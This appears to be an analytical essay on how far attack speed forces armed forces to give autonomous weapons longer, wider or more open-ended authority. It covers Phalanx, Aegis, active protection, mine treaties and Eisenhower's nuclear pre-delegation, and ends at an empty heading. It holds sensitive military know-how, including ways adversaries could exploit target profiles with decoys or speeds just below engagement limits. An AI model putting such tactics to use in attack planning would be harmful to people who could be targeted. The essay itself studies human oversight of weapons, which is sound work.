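Early in 2024 a cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. US destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles eight miles out or more, according to officials cited in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. If a missile flies at 0.3 kilometres per second, it covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and one mile in about five. A crew with time to approve a shot at eight miles may have almost none left if that shot misses, so it has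 to decide in advance whether the gun may fire by itself.

Propeller drones are much slower. If a radar detects one 10 kilometres from the ship and it flies at 0.05 kilometres per second, the same formula and allowance leave 88 seconds for decisions, enough for 17 approvals. Detection range matters more than speed here, since detecting the drone at 6 kilometres would leave only about 8 seconds. The propeller drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities fly at roughly this speed, so similar arithmetic should apply to them, but these figures are calculated and don't record how much time Ukrainian crews had.

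Armoured vehicles have the least time to respond. An active protection system detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and fires a small charge or projectile to stop it. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only when launched from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one launched from within 10 metres. At 0.3 kilometres per second, a missile launched from 400 metres away arrives in 1.3 seconds.

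| Attack | Warning before impact | Time for human decisions | Five-second approvals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sea-skimming missile (illustrative) | 33 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 |
| Slow sea-skimming missile (illustrative) | 92 seconds | 64 seconds | 12 |
| Ballistic missile in the Red Sea (captain's account) | 1 to 2 minutes | 9 to 15 seconds | 1 to 3 |
| Propeller drone first seen at 10 km (illustrative) | 200 seconds | 88 seconds | 17 |
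| Anti-tank missile from 400 m (illustrative speed) | 1.3 seconds | None | 0 |

### What crews hand over in automatic mode

Defenders usually use automatic modes for the cases in the lower rows of such a table, and against large raids. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) that at least 30 countries had defences with such modes.

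Sailors control the Phalanx from a local panel or from the ship's combat information centre. In manual mode the system finds a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. In automatic mode its computer picks the target, fires, and assesses whether the target is destroyed. The operator can still break off an engagement with a manual override, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a technical description of the gun. Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, that the system can reportedly track six targets at once.

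People exercise much of their control over the Phalanx before an attack. Its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a lower and an upper limit. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that people can adjust those limits. More generally, operators of air defences load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and use them to mark zones where it is safe to fire. These settings can protect an airliner even when nobody has time to veto the shot.

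Aegis is a combat system that links a ship's radar, missiles and guns. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill" and able to track more than 100 targets. If each approval took five seconds, 100 approvals would take over eight minutes. NAVSEA, the command responsible for the Navy's ships, describes automation that "minimizes operator dependency". But Boulanin and Verbruggen report that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. For other targets, the crew decides whether to fire.

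The step that hands over control can be easy to overlook. If a Patriot battery is in auto-fire mode and the crew brings it from standby to "ready", it may engage any threat it is tracking. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* describes this step as amounting to an order to fire. In 2003, one crew either didn't know this or had forgotten it, with fatal results.

Active protection systems leave even less for the crew to do. Boulanin and Verbruggen examined 17 models and found that their makers had designed every one to go from detection to firing without a human. The crew can override the system or switch it off, but they can't react to a particular rocket in time. Their main decision is whether to have the system on, which matters because many of these systems fire explosive rounds that can injure people nearby. When Israel's Trophy is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, it reportedly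 shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator.

On a ship, the crew may have long enough to veto a shot, which is better than having no say but gives them no extra time to think. An officer who has 15 seconds to check eight tracks gets under two seconds for each, whether the task is to approve shots or to stop them. If time runs out, the system holds fire under an approval rule and missiles get through, whereas under a veto rule it fires. Bode and Watts find that when an air-defence system runs at machine speed, a formal requirement for approval can in practice become a veto with a time limit.

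CNAS describes another safeguard in its 2015 presentation. Because people are aboard or beside these defences, they can physically disable one that ignores their commands. This would come too late to stop the first mistaken shot but might prevent later ones.

### Can a defender buy time instead?

Bode and Watts quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, as saying in 2019 that with modern speeds and reaction times there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. A sceptic could reply that the defender partly chooses how much time it has. The ship in the worked example has 15 seconds because its radar is 20 metres above the water, and the defender could put the radar elsewhere.

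A taller mast helps only a little, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the radar's height. Raising the radar from 20 to 30 metres adds about five seconds against the fast missile, enough for roughly one more approval. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres helps far more. Its horizon is about 235 kilometres away, so the fast missile would be in view for over four minutes before it had to be hit. The officer could consider all eight missiles separately before any of them crossed the ship's own horizon.

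In practice the gain would be smaller. The aircraft's radar has to pick out a small missile against the waves at long range, and the defender has to keep an aircraft in the air day and night, with a working link to the ship. An enemy who knew the ship relied on the aircraft would attack it or jam the link first. But even one of those four minutes would be enough for eight approvals, so the sceptic is right about many attacks at sea.

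Warning can also come before anyone launches a missile. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told CBS that his force would often detect a Houthi surveillance drone and then face an attack five or ten minutes later. In the six to nine hours before the USS Stockdale came under attack in late 2024, its crew used feedback from analysts ashore at least three times to adjust the ship's radar and tactics, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

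This kind of warning doesn't directly lengthen the time budget, because nobody can approve a shot at a missile that is still on its launcher. But the crew can use the warning to clear the deck and divide up the sky, which leaves less to do when the missile appears. They can also keep the gun in manual mode until an attack seems likely.

Designers can shorten the time each approval takes. If better screens and training cut it from five seconds to three, an officer could approve five shots in the fast raid instead of three. This work has to happen early because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Approval time can only be cut so far, since an officer who has learned to approve in one second is probably no longer checking anything.

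Some defenders can avoid the attack. The largest container lines sent their ships around Africa instead of through the Red Sea, which added as much as a month and a million dollars in fuel to a voyage. The warships had to stay because their task was to keep the route open. The United States struck Houthi launch sites regularly from 11 January 2024, but the attacks were continuing when CBS broadcast its report the following month.

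A defender can also automate responses that do not destroy anything. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe "soft-kill" measures, such as jammers that stop a guided missile from staying locked on to a vehicle. A jammer that switches itself on by mistake is much less likely to kill someone than a gun that fires by mistake, so a commander can let it act at machine speed while delegating far less. But soft-kill measures don't work on some weapons, such as ordinary rocket-propelled grenades, which have no guidance system to confuse.

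Buying time works best for a force with several layers of defence, because people can control the outer layers and leave automatic fire for whatever gets through. The Gravely's narrow escape suggests why such a force would still want that automatic last layer. A tank in a city street may have only one layer. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that one attraction of active protection is that it reduces the need for heavier armour. If someone fires a rocket from a window across the road, there is no time for a human to approve the response, so a crew that doesn't want an automatic defence has to carry heavier armour or stay off the street.

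## Does speed also force longer authority without renewed approval?

A tank's active protection system has to be on before anyone fires a rocket at the tank. A ship's gun must also be armed in advance if arming it takes longer than a missile takes to arrive. A commander who had an hour's warning could leave the gun in manual mode and arm it when the warning came. But if the warning is only 20 seconds, the gun must have permission to fire whenever an attack is possible, which in a long war could mean months.

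The best argument that a fast adversary forces a defender to extend persistence as well as tempo is that the machine has to stand ready for longer when there is less warning. A gap in its authority would also be dangerous, because an enemy who learned when the gap occurred would attack then.

The argument establishes that authority has to be continuous, but not that it has to go unreviewed. Three months of cover could come from a single three-month permission or from 540 four-hour permissions, each granted before the previous one runs out. Either way, the gun is armed when the missile arrives, but its persistence is three months in the first case and four hours in the second.

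### Renewing before the attack

Suppose a gun can respond within 20 seconds of detecting a missile, and its authority to fire lasts four hours. Before each term ends, an officer spends two minutes checking whether airliners have changed their routes, whether friendly aircraft are due and whether the threat still exists. The six daily checks take 12 minutes, or about 0.8% of the day. The old authority stays in force during each check, so the gun can respond within 20 seconds no matter when its authority was last renewed.

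The time needed to renew approval grows with the number of weapons. An officer who checked 30 guns separately would spend a quarter of the day on it, and 120 guns would take the whole day. A force with thousands of small drones would have to renew approval for them in groups or appoint more officers. This limit depends on how many weapons the defender owns, so faster missiles wouldn't change it.

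U.S. policy already includes something close to renewed approval. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from its operator. The directive lets commanders decide how long the period is.

The policy also makes an exception for speed. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" can skip this review if an operator supervises them and they attack objects rather than people. So where the case for speed is strongest, the policy relaxes a procurement rule but still requires human supervision.

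### When nobody can renew

All this assumes that someone can renew the authority. Jamming may cut the link between the officer and the weapon, a fight may outlast the term and leave nobody free to make the check, or the attack may kill everyone with the power to renew.

Suppose an enemy cuts the link for six hours and the gun's authority lasts four. If the officer renewed it just before the link failed, the gun has no authority for the last two hours. If it was about to expire, the gun has no authority for all six. The table gives the same calculation for other terms, assuming a two-minute check at the end of each and an outage that is equally likely to begin at any moment.

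| Length of term | Share of one officer's time | Hours uncovered in a six-hour outage | Average hours uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6.7% | 5.5 to 6 | 5.75 |
| 1 hour | 3.3% | 5 to 6 | 5.5 |
| 4 hours | 0.8% | 2 to 6 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 0 to 6 | 2.25 |
| 24 hours | 0.1% | 0 to 6 | 0.75 |

An officer can shorten the time without authority by renewing early. If the officer checks every hour, and each renewal restores the full four hours, at least three hours of authority remain whenever the link fails. The six-hour outage then leaves two to three hours uncovered. A seven-hour term renewed every hour would cover all of it. In general, the term has to equal the longest outage the defender wants to cover plus the interval between renewals.

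That rule doesn't include missile speed. A base facing supersonic missiles and a base facing propeller drones need the same term if the enemy can jam either for six hours. The enemy still influences the term, because it decides how long to jam. If it discovers that the guns stop firing after seven hours, it has a reason to jam for eight.

The simplest remedy for lost links is to put the person who renews the weapon's authority beside the weapon. A ship's crew doesn't need a radio link to its own gun, and a U.S. Army air-defence crew that loses contact with headquarters still has its own commander. Lost links are therefore a problem mainly for weapons with nobody nearby.

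A fight that outlasts the term is usually easier to handle. The USS Laboon's ten-hour engagement in the Red Sea would have outlasted two four-hour terms, but the targets came an average of 35 minutes apart, so someone could probably have spared two minutes for a check.

If a missile arrived every three seconds, 40 would arrive during one check. The gun would keep firing under its existing authority, but one officer couldn't properly run the defence and do the check at the same time. The crew could assign renewal to someone else or, if the authority would expire during a raid, extend it until the raid ends, up to a fixed limit. A faster or denser attack lengthens persistence in this case, though probably by minutes or hours rather than weeks.

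If an attack kills the officer who renews the AI's authority, a deputy can take over. A list of deputies works unless the attack can kill or cut off everyone on it at once, which nuclear war planners seriously feared.

### Falling silent or carrying on

Whoever sets a term also has to decide what the weapon does if the term expires without renewal. Stopping fire may leave its own side undefended, but continuing means acting on instructions that nobody has checked against the current situation.

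The right choice depends on the odds. Suppose there is a one in ten chance during the uncovered hours of an attack that the gun would stop, and a one in a thousand chance that the gun would shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. Carrying on is then better unless the mistake would be more than a hundred times as bad as the attack. A warship in wartime, far from any air route, might face odds like these. For a drone looking for armoured vehicles near a town, flying home could easily be the better choice, since its owners would lose only an opportunity.

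The U.S. Department of Defense took a middle course for some weapons in the 2012 version of its directive. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, the rule barred it from selecting and engaging new targets by itself, but not from attacking targets that an authorized operator had already selected. Similarly, a ship's gun could lose its general permission to fire after four hours but still be allowed to fire at anything about to hit the ship.

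### Jamming, distance and water

NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine predicts AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", which is a claim about tempo. But the usual reason for letting a weapon operate longer without a human decision is that people may be unable to reach it. For example, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It recommends that policy emphasize the human judgment that authorizes force before deployment.

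The weapons fit this explanation fairly well. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, contrasts older weapons, often fixed in place and located with their operators, with newer ones that can cover a larger area for longer. The older weapons include many of those built to meet the fastest attacks, so the growth in duration has come largely from weapons that travel away from their operators.

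In Ukraine, jammers often cut the radio link to small attack drones as they approach their targets. Some drones therefore have terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps steering towards it after the link fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI, uses the term "last mile targeting" for the role of AI in weapons that have limited autonomy or lose contact with their operators.

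The extra time without renewed approval can be very short. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds, during which it has authority to strike one object that a person chose. The adversary's speed has little to do with this delegation, since the target might be a parked lorry. The drone would have much broader authority if it could look for another lorry after missing the first.

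Distance matters more for loitering anti-radar weapons such as Israel's Harpy. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision is to launch the missile. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets and that its current systems have no loitering mode. But its promotional material described a weapon that "loiters for many hours, detecting and attacking emitting targets".

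Harpy is a fairly good example of why authority might have to be ready at any hour. A radar crew that fears attack may transmit only briefly, so the weapon has to be overhead, with permission to dive, and react quickly when the crew transmits. The wait is long because the crew chooses when to do so. With a working link, an officer could renew the permission every half hour. If each check took two minutes, the 12 checks in a six-hour flight would take 24 minutes. Without a link, the permission can last as long as the weapon's fuel.

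Renewing approval is harder still underwater. Most radio waves fade within a short distance in the sea. Sound carries further but travels at only about 1.5 kilometres per second, so a weapon 100 kilometres away would wait more than two minutes for an answer to its request for renewal. The signal might also reveal the weapon's position.

The American CAPTOR mine suggests that an adversary's speed is not the main reason for long persistence. The mine waited for months without renewed approval, yet its targets were submarines, which take over three minutes to travel a kilometre at ten knots.

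### Expiry dates for mines

Governments have tried to limit the persistence of mines for more than a century. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, prohibits unanchored ones unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The rule therefore allows an unanchored mine to remain dangerous without human control, but for no more than an hour.

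The convention requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, but it sets no limit in hours for mines that stay in place. Countries at war undertake "to do their utmost" to make those mines harmless within a limited time. If nobody is still watching the mines, the country that laid them must announce the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit", which leaves a navy a good deal of discretion.

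The convention also applies only if every country in the war has joined it. A legal article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. The convention covers only contact mines, which effectively excludes modern influence mines that react to signals from a ship, such as its noise or magnetism. The article still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice.

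The rules for land mines are more exact. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% of the activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

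The backup works by using up a component the mine needs, such as its battery. The authority ends without anyone sending a signal, so an enemy can't keep the mine active by jamming. A drone or a gun could have a similar timer, but its owners would have to accept that it might stop working when they need it.

The same limits apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines, unless the mines are in a marked area that military personnel monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. The army must also clear the mines before abandoning the area, or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Human supervision can therefore replace the expiry date. Certain mines that throw fragments in one direction do not need the fence for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away.

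The protocol has gaps as well. It excludes anti-ship mines, and it requires scattered mines other than anti-personnel mines to self-destruct or self-neutralize only "to the extent feasible". An army also no longer has to fence and monitor a mined area if enemy action forces it out. The treaties limit how long a mine may remain active, but not how quickly it may explode once someone sets it off. Proposals for rules on autonomous weapons also include limits on duration.

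### Eisenhower's advance orders

During the 1950s President Eisenhower authorized senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first. He delegated to people rather than machines, but this is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that speed doesn't force authority to last longer without renewed approval. Short warning of attack and the fear of losing the president arose together, and they led to standing authority that lasted for years.

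Burr (2001), a historian at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, traces how this began. In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. A broader authorization in May 1957 covered responses to attacks on major American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear strike on the United States if nobody could reach the president.

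The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gives two reasons for letting the head of the long-range bomber force act without a specific decision by the president. He could act if "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly ruled out such a decision. The chiefs also called the authorization an emergency measure, needed because an attack might disrupt communications. It remained effective only until the commander could reach the president or someone empowered to act for him. The ready time could therefore last for years, while the firing time was supposed to end when contact was restored.

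These reasons led to different permissions. According to a 1964 White House summary described by the National Security Archive, commanders could act without consulting the president against threats high in the atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers and submarines about to launch missiles. If Soviet forces attacked the United States or American forces abroad, a commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as this was consistent with preserving the command. Commanders needed the president's order to retaliate for a nuclear attack unless it had become impossible to communicate with him.

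Speed thus justified nearly automatic permission for a limited kind of defence, while permission to retaliate against the Soviet Union depended on losing contact. The division wasn't strict, because commanders overseas could also use nuclear weapons against hostile forces without the president's approval if they had to act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat. In 1958 Eisenhower acknowledged that the need for a rapid response might require "greater delegation", but he thought giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

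A defender of the orders could reply that speed and lost contact were the same problem. A slow attack would have given the president time to decide or to reach a shelter, whereas a fast surprise attack might kill him before he could do either. That seems right, so a fast enough adversary can sometimes force longer authority by removing the people who would renew it. But this requires an attack that destroys or isolates the whole chain of command, not just one that is too fast for someone to approve each shot.

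Presidents could also make sure that somebody survived to decide. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, cites notes from a 1964 meeting that list the vice president and then the defence secretary as next in line. Later administrations made elaborate plans to keep a government functioning after an attack. It is not publicly known whether those plans have replaced the advance orders.

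Using silence as a trigger carried its own risk, because communication links also fail in peacetime. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to try every available means of finding out whether an attack had occurred, but allowed him to assume one had if he established that communication was impossible. The links between Hawaii and Washington reportedly failed so regularly that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, held the authority for some part of every day, and he delegated it further under similar conditions.

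The Atlantic orders did include one way to reconsider. The commander had to tell the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Unlike a missile, a bomber would be in flight long enough for somebody to regain contact and change the decision.

Standing authority also requires someone to describe the attack before it happens. Under the draft instructions, commanders could assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft engaged in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc or China. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a White House staff analysis of the draft instructions from August 1958, pointed out that it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The memorandum also warned that "defence" with long-range weapons could become equivalent to retaliation.

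By the 1960s the instructions, now under the code name Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was conventional or accidental. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changes, and he approved them the next day. Commanders could now order a limited response against the appropriate country, and were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Johnson had reviewed and approved the earlier instructions in March 1964, so they remained in force for more than four years after a president had renewed them.

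## Does speed also force wider targets, areas or goals?

The weapons that people allow to fire fastest have usually had narrow lists of targets. In a 2020 review, Boulanin and colleagues found that existing autonomous weapons can typically attack only predefined objects, and only when the time between identifying a target and hitting it seems too short for a person to act. Defence against incoming missiles is the main example. Robotic sentry guns can also find and track targets by themselves, but a human then decides whether to fire.

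This finding describes what armed forces have done and doesn't prove that they had no other choice. Engineers may have started with missiles because radar can pick them out fairly easily. Sea mines also fit the finding poorly, since they fire without approval at slow-moving targets. Still, a ship's close-in gun and a tank's active protection system have some of the narrowest authority, when they should have the widest if a faster enemy always required wider authority.

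### Why a narrow profile makes fast fire tolerable

In a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organization that campaigns on weapons, Richard Moyes classifies weapons by what a person has to specify. Someone firing a rifle or an artillery shell chooses where and when the force lands, whereas someone using a mine or a missile-defence gun specifies only a kind of thing, and the weapon's sensors determine the time and place. The description of that kind of thing, the target profile, then has to select the target, as a rifleman does by aiming.

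A profile can only use what a sensor measures, such as weight, heat, sound or a radar signal, so it rarely matches the intended targets exactly. Moyes gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms. Soldiers can set it off, but so can farmers, children and goats. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms will react to fewer things, but a tractor can still set it off.

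A profile for incoming missiles can fit much better because hardly anything else flies towards a warship at several hundred metres per second, just above the waves. Boulanin and colleagues add that a missile is a military object by nature and will still be one when the interceptor reaches it. A bridge, however, may carry tanks in the morning and buses in the afternoon, so someone has to keep checking whether it is a lawful target and who is on it.

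A narrow target profile makes fast fire tolerable because it lets people make the difficult judgements beforehand. Before an attack, they have to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the harm to bystanders would be excessive. If nearly everything that matches the profile is a missile over open water, they can settle both questions days in advance, and the machine only has to establish that an object matches. If the profile covers lorries, the answers depend on what each lorry is carrying and who is near it at the time.

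However, Moyes points out that a very narrow profile may miss real targets whose sensor readings differ slightly from the pattern. A cruder profile catches more real targets but also more of the wrong things, so people need to control more strictly where they use it.

### How breadth multiplies mistakes

Suppose a classifier, the software that labels each track, correctly flags 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the weapon fires at everything the classifier flags, the expected number of false engagements is

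false engagements = 0.01 × (all tracks − hostile tracks)

A ship in a quiet stretch of sea might have 20 candidate tracks, 10 of them hostile. If its classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless tracks, the ship would make about one false engagement in every ten such raids. A system that guards a whole region might have 1,000 tracks, 15 of them hostile. The same classifier would wrongly flag about 10 of the 985 harmless tracks, so about two in five of the system's engagements would be mistakes.

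| Situation | Tracks | Hostile | Correct engagements | False engagements | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ship, quiet sea | 20 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Whole region | 1,000 | 15 | 14.85 | 9.85 | 40% |
| Whole region, after a filter for speed and course | 30 | 15 | 14.85 | 0.15 | 1% |

The equation has no term for speed. With equally accurate classifiers, a gun that took a minute over each track would make as many mistakes as one that took a second. Mistakes increase with the number of harmless objects within reach, which grows with the area covered. Widening a circle's radius from 5 kilometres to 50 multiplies its area by 100. If traffic is evenly spread, the number of harmless tracks rises from 10 to 1,000 and the number of false engagements from 0.1 to 10.

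In the last row of the table, the regional system filters out everything that isn't approaching a defended place at missile speed. This leaves perhaps 30 tracks and nearly eliminates false engagements. The Phalanx gun's checks on speed and course work in roughly this way. The table's result is optimistic, though, because the 15 harmless tracks that pass the filter are the ones that most resemble missiles.

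To do as well as the ship without a filter, the regional system would need a classifier that wrongly flags only about one harmless track in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement. Designers could also require stronger evidence before the classifier flags a track, but then more missiles would get through.

Speed can still affect the error rate indirectly. A radar gathers less evidence about an object in two seconds than in a minute, so a classifier will probably make more mistakes in a fast attack. But a higher error rate is a reason to narrow the system's scope as the tempo rises.

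### The case for a wider scope

A defender who keeps to a narrow target profile may still lose, because enemies build weapons that fall outside it. A gun set to ignore everything slower than 100 metres per second will let through a propeller drone flying at 50, even if the crew has plenty of time. Lowering the limit to 40 lets the gun attack the drone, but it also makes light aircraft and helicopters possible targets.

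The defender can often widen the profile between attacks. If the new drones appear on Monday, an officer may be able to approve a new limit on Tuesday. In that case a person widens the profile, and does so because the drones are unfamiliar rather than fast.

The argument is harder to answer if the enemy can adapt during a raid, for example with software that varies the drones' flight paths until some get through. Nobody could rewrite the target profile in time, so the defender might need a weapon that rewrites its own. Moyes would ban any weapon that can change the conditions under which it uses force. Commanders can't judge the likely results of using a weapon unless they understand what falls within its target profile, and they can't understand that if the profile may change after launch.

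A profile based on behaviour avoids part of this problem. "Anything that will hit this ship within 20 seconds" covers a missile no one has seen before, without giving the gun any new authority during the raid. Such a profile works well for a ship at sea, but less well beside an airport, where many harmless aircraft descend towards the ground.

Enemies can also learn a profile and exploit it. Boulanin and colleagues warn that an intelligent adversary could easily trick autonomous systems, which adapt poorly to situations their programmers didn't foresee. An attacker who discovers the minimum speed at which the gun will engage a target can fly just below it. The defender can widen the profile in response, but the attacker can exploit that too. If a gun has ammunition for 20 engagements and fires at everything that approaches, 20 cheap decoys will use it all up.

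The need to destroy launchers is another reason for wider scope. If the enemy has more missiles than the defender has interceptors, shooting down missiles only postpones defeat. Suppose a launcher can fire eight missiles in a night and the defender uses two interceptors against each missile. Destroying the launcher before it fires saves 16 interceptors. But the defender must then attack vehicles as well as missiles, over land as well as sea, and aim to end the attacks rather than survive the latest one.

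The defender usually has longer to decide about a launcher, however. If its crew needs ten minutes to set up, fire and drive away, that is 40 times the 15 seconds that the ship in the earlier example had against a fast raid. Someone may have time to look at a picture of the vehicle and the houses around it. If 50 launchers appeared at once, the approvals would pile up just as they do on a ship, but the officers could work far from the fighting and the defender could add more of them. (Cyber defenders face a similar temptation to strike back at the source of an attack.)

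The Pentagon did not field LOCAAS, its launcher-hunting weapon, because it might hit the wrong target. A defender may well need to attack more kinds of target while still requiring human approval before a machine attacks them.

### Coordinating many weapons

Four ships that defend themselves separately may all fire at the same missile and leave another untouched. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to assign eight missiles to four ships, and about 1.1 trillion ways to assign 20. No officer can compare these plans in 15 seconds. An officer could assign each ship a quarter of the sky in advance, but if all the missiles came from the north, one ship would have to stop them all while the other three had no targets.

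In this case a fast attack does force a defender to widen the area and the goal, though the targets are still only incoming missiles. The software needs permission to fire weapons from several ships over a larger area, and its goal changes from stopping one missile to limiting the damage to a fleet. If it can't stop every missile, it may have to protect an aircraft carrier and let a supply ship be hit. People can rank the ships beforehand, but they will have no time to reconsider the ranking during the raid.

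The political scientist Michael Horowitz divides autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems, which helps to show where scope widens. A munition, such as a homing torpedo, attacks once. A platform, such as an armed drone, can carry several weapons and may return to use more. An operational system does the work of a commander and staff, planning a battle and assigning many platforms to it. Soldiers call this battle management.

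Munitions and platforms are usually under the most pressure to act fast, because they engage an incoming missile in its last seconds of flight. Broad goals are found mainly in operational systems, which make most of their decisions over minutes, hours or days. A fleet's missile defence is the exception, because it combines battle management with a deadline of a few seconds.

Commanders can keep that exception small. They might let software share out interceptors for the length of a raid but require an officer to approve any attack on a launcher, an airfield or anything else that isn't already flying towards the fleet.

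### The hyperwar argument

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, expect machine speed to spread from the last seconds of a raid to whole campaigns. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017), they call this "hyperwar", a conflict in which human decisions almost disappear from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. People would supply "broad, high-level inputs", and machines would plan the mission, carry it out and adapt it, making thousands of decisions without further human input.

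Allen and Husain combine several claims, only some of which are about speed:

| Claim | What it concerns | Authority it would widen |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can decide and respond almost instantly | Speed | Tempo |
| Machines don't tire, and copies of software can make any number of decisions | Workload, which extra staff can partly absorb | Tempo |
| Software can gather scattered sensors and weapons against one point, then disperse them | Mainly complexity | Area and number of weapons |
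| Machines can swap one set of skills for another and adapt to a new mission | Complexity | Goals, and probably targets |
| The side with more autonomous, simultaneous action will win | Competition | All of these, if true |

They illustrate the argument with an invented battle in May 2027, in which a swarm of drones, some supersonic, attacks an American destroyer. The captain already has extra authority to engage attackers because the threat level is high. He launches the ship's defensive drones with a sweep of his hand, and they fight the swarm without further orders in a battle that lasts minutes. Even in this story, a person starts the engagement and the machines attack only what is coming at the ship.

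Allen and Husain also make different claims about each level of war. They expect the cycle of decision and action to shrink to fractions of a second at the tactical level. One level up, they predict that commanders will find and attack enemy formations "far more quickly". At the strategic level, they mostly describe a human commander who sees and understands more. Their claims about speed alone therefore don't imply a machine with broad goals.

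Physical movement also slows a campaign. A ship travelling at 30 knots takes about 18 hours to cover 1,000 kilometres, no matter how fast its computers are. A machine might replan an air campaign in a second, but the aircraft would still have to land and refuel. These delays leave time for a person to make many of the decisions about goals.

A proponent of the hyperwar argument could reasonably reply that any instruction has to cover everything that might happen before a person next reviews it. If the enemy changes its plan every ten minutes and the defender's staff revises its orders every six hours, the enemy can make 36 changes between revisions. An order to destroy a particular radar could be out of date after the first change, while an order to "keep these three airfields usable" would still make sense after all 36. A faster enemy therefore pushes commanders towards broader instructions,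 even if no single decision is urgent.

This is probably the best argument that speed forces wider goals, and it is partly right. But the staff could revise its orders every hour, which would cut 36 changes to six, or write conditional orders for the most likely changes. If that is still too slow, the machine could replan by itself within a fixed area and a fixed list of target types. Its goal would be somewhat broader, but it would not be allowed to attack a new kind of target, even if its plan called for one.

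Allen and Husain would presumably answer that an enemy without such limits would win. That may be true in some fights, but they support the claim with fiction. Whether it is true depends on how often the extra freedom leads to a good attack rather than a mistaken one.

### One command or an open-ended mandate

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of AI that act in the world. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next, while a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-term aims. Bostrom was writing about machines far more capable than today's weapons, but his distinction helps separate wide targets from wide goals.

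An order to destroy every radar that transmits in an enemy country tonight is like a command to a genie. It covers a huge area and perhaps hundreds of targets, but the goal is simple, and the machine's authority ends in the morning. An order to stop the enemy from using radar in one valley for the rest of the war is closer to a sovereign's mandate. The valley is small, but a machine that can choose its own methods might attack the power line that supplies the radars or the bridge their spare parts cross. A broad goal can therefore widen the list of targets unless someone limits the list separately.

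The risk of the nationwide order is also easier to estimate, because planners can roughly count the harmless transmitters in the country and use the false-engagement equation. The equation helps much less with the valley order, because nobody can count the objects a plan will include until the machine has made it.

An enemy's speed might justify parts of either order. If a radar transmits for only a few seconds, a machine may need permission to attack it immediately. But a power line stays where it is, so a person can decide whether to attack it.

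Bostrom also describes a genie that predicts the results of a command and asks for confirmation before carrying it out. He notes that a sovereign could have the same feature. A ship's crew with 15 seconds can hardly spare the time to confirm, but a commander setting goals for the next day of a campaign probably could.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

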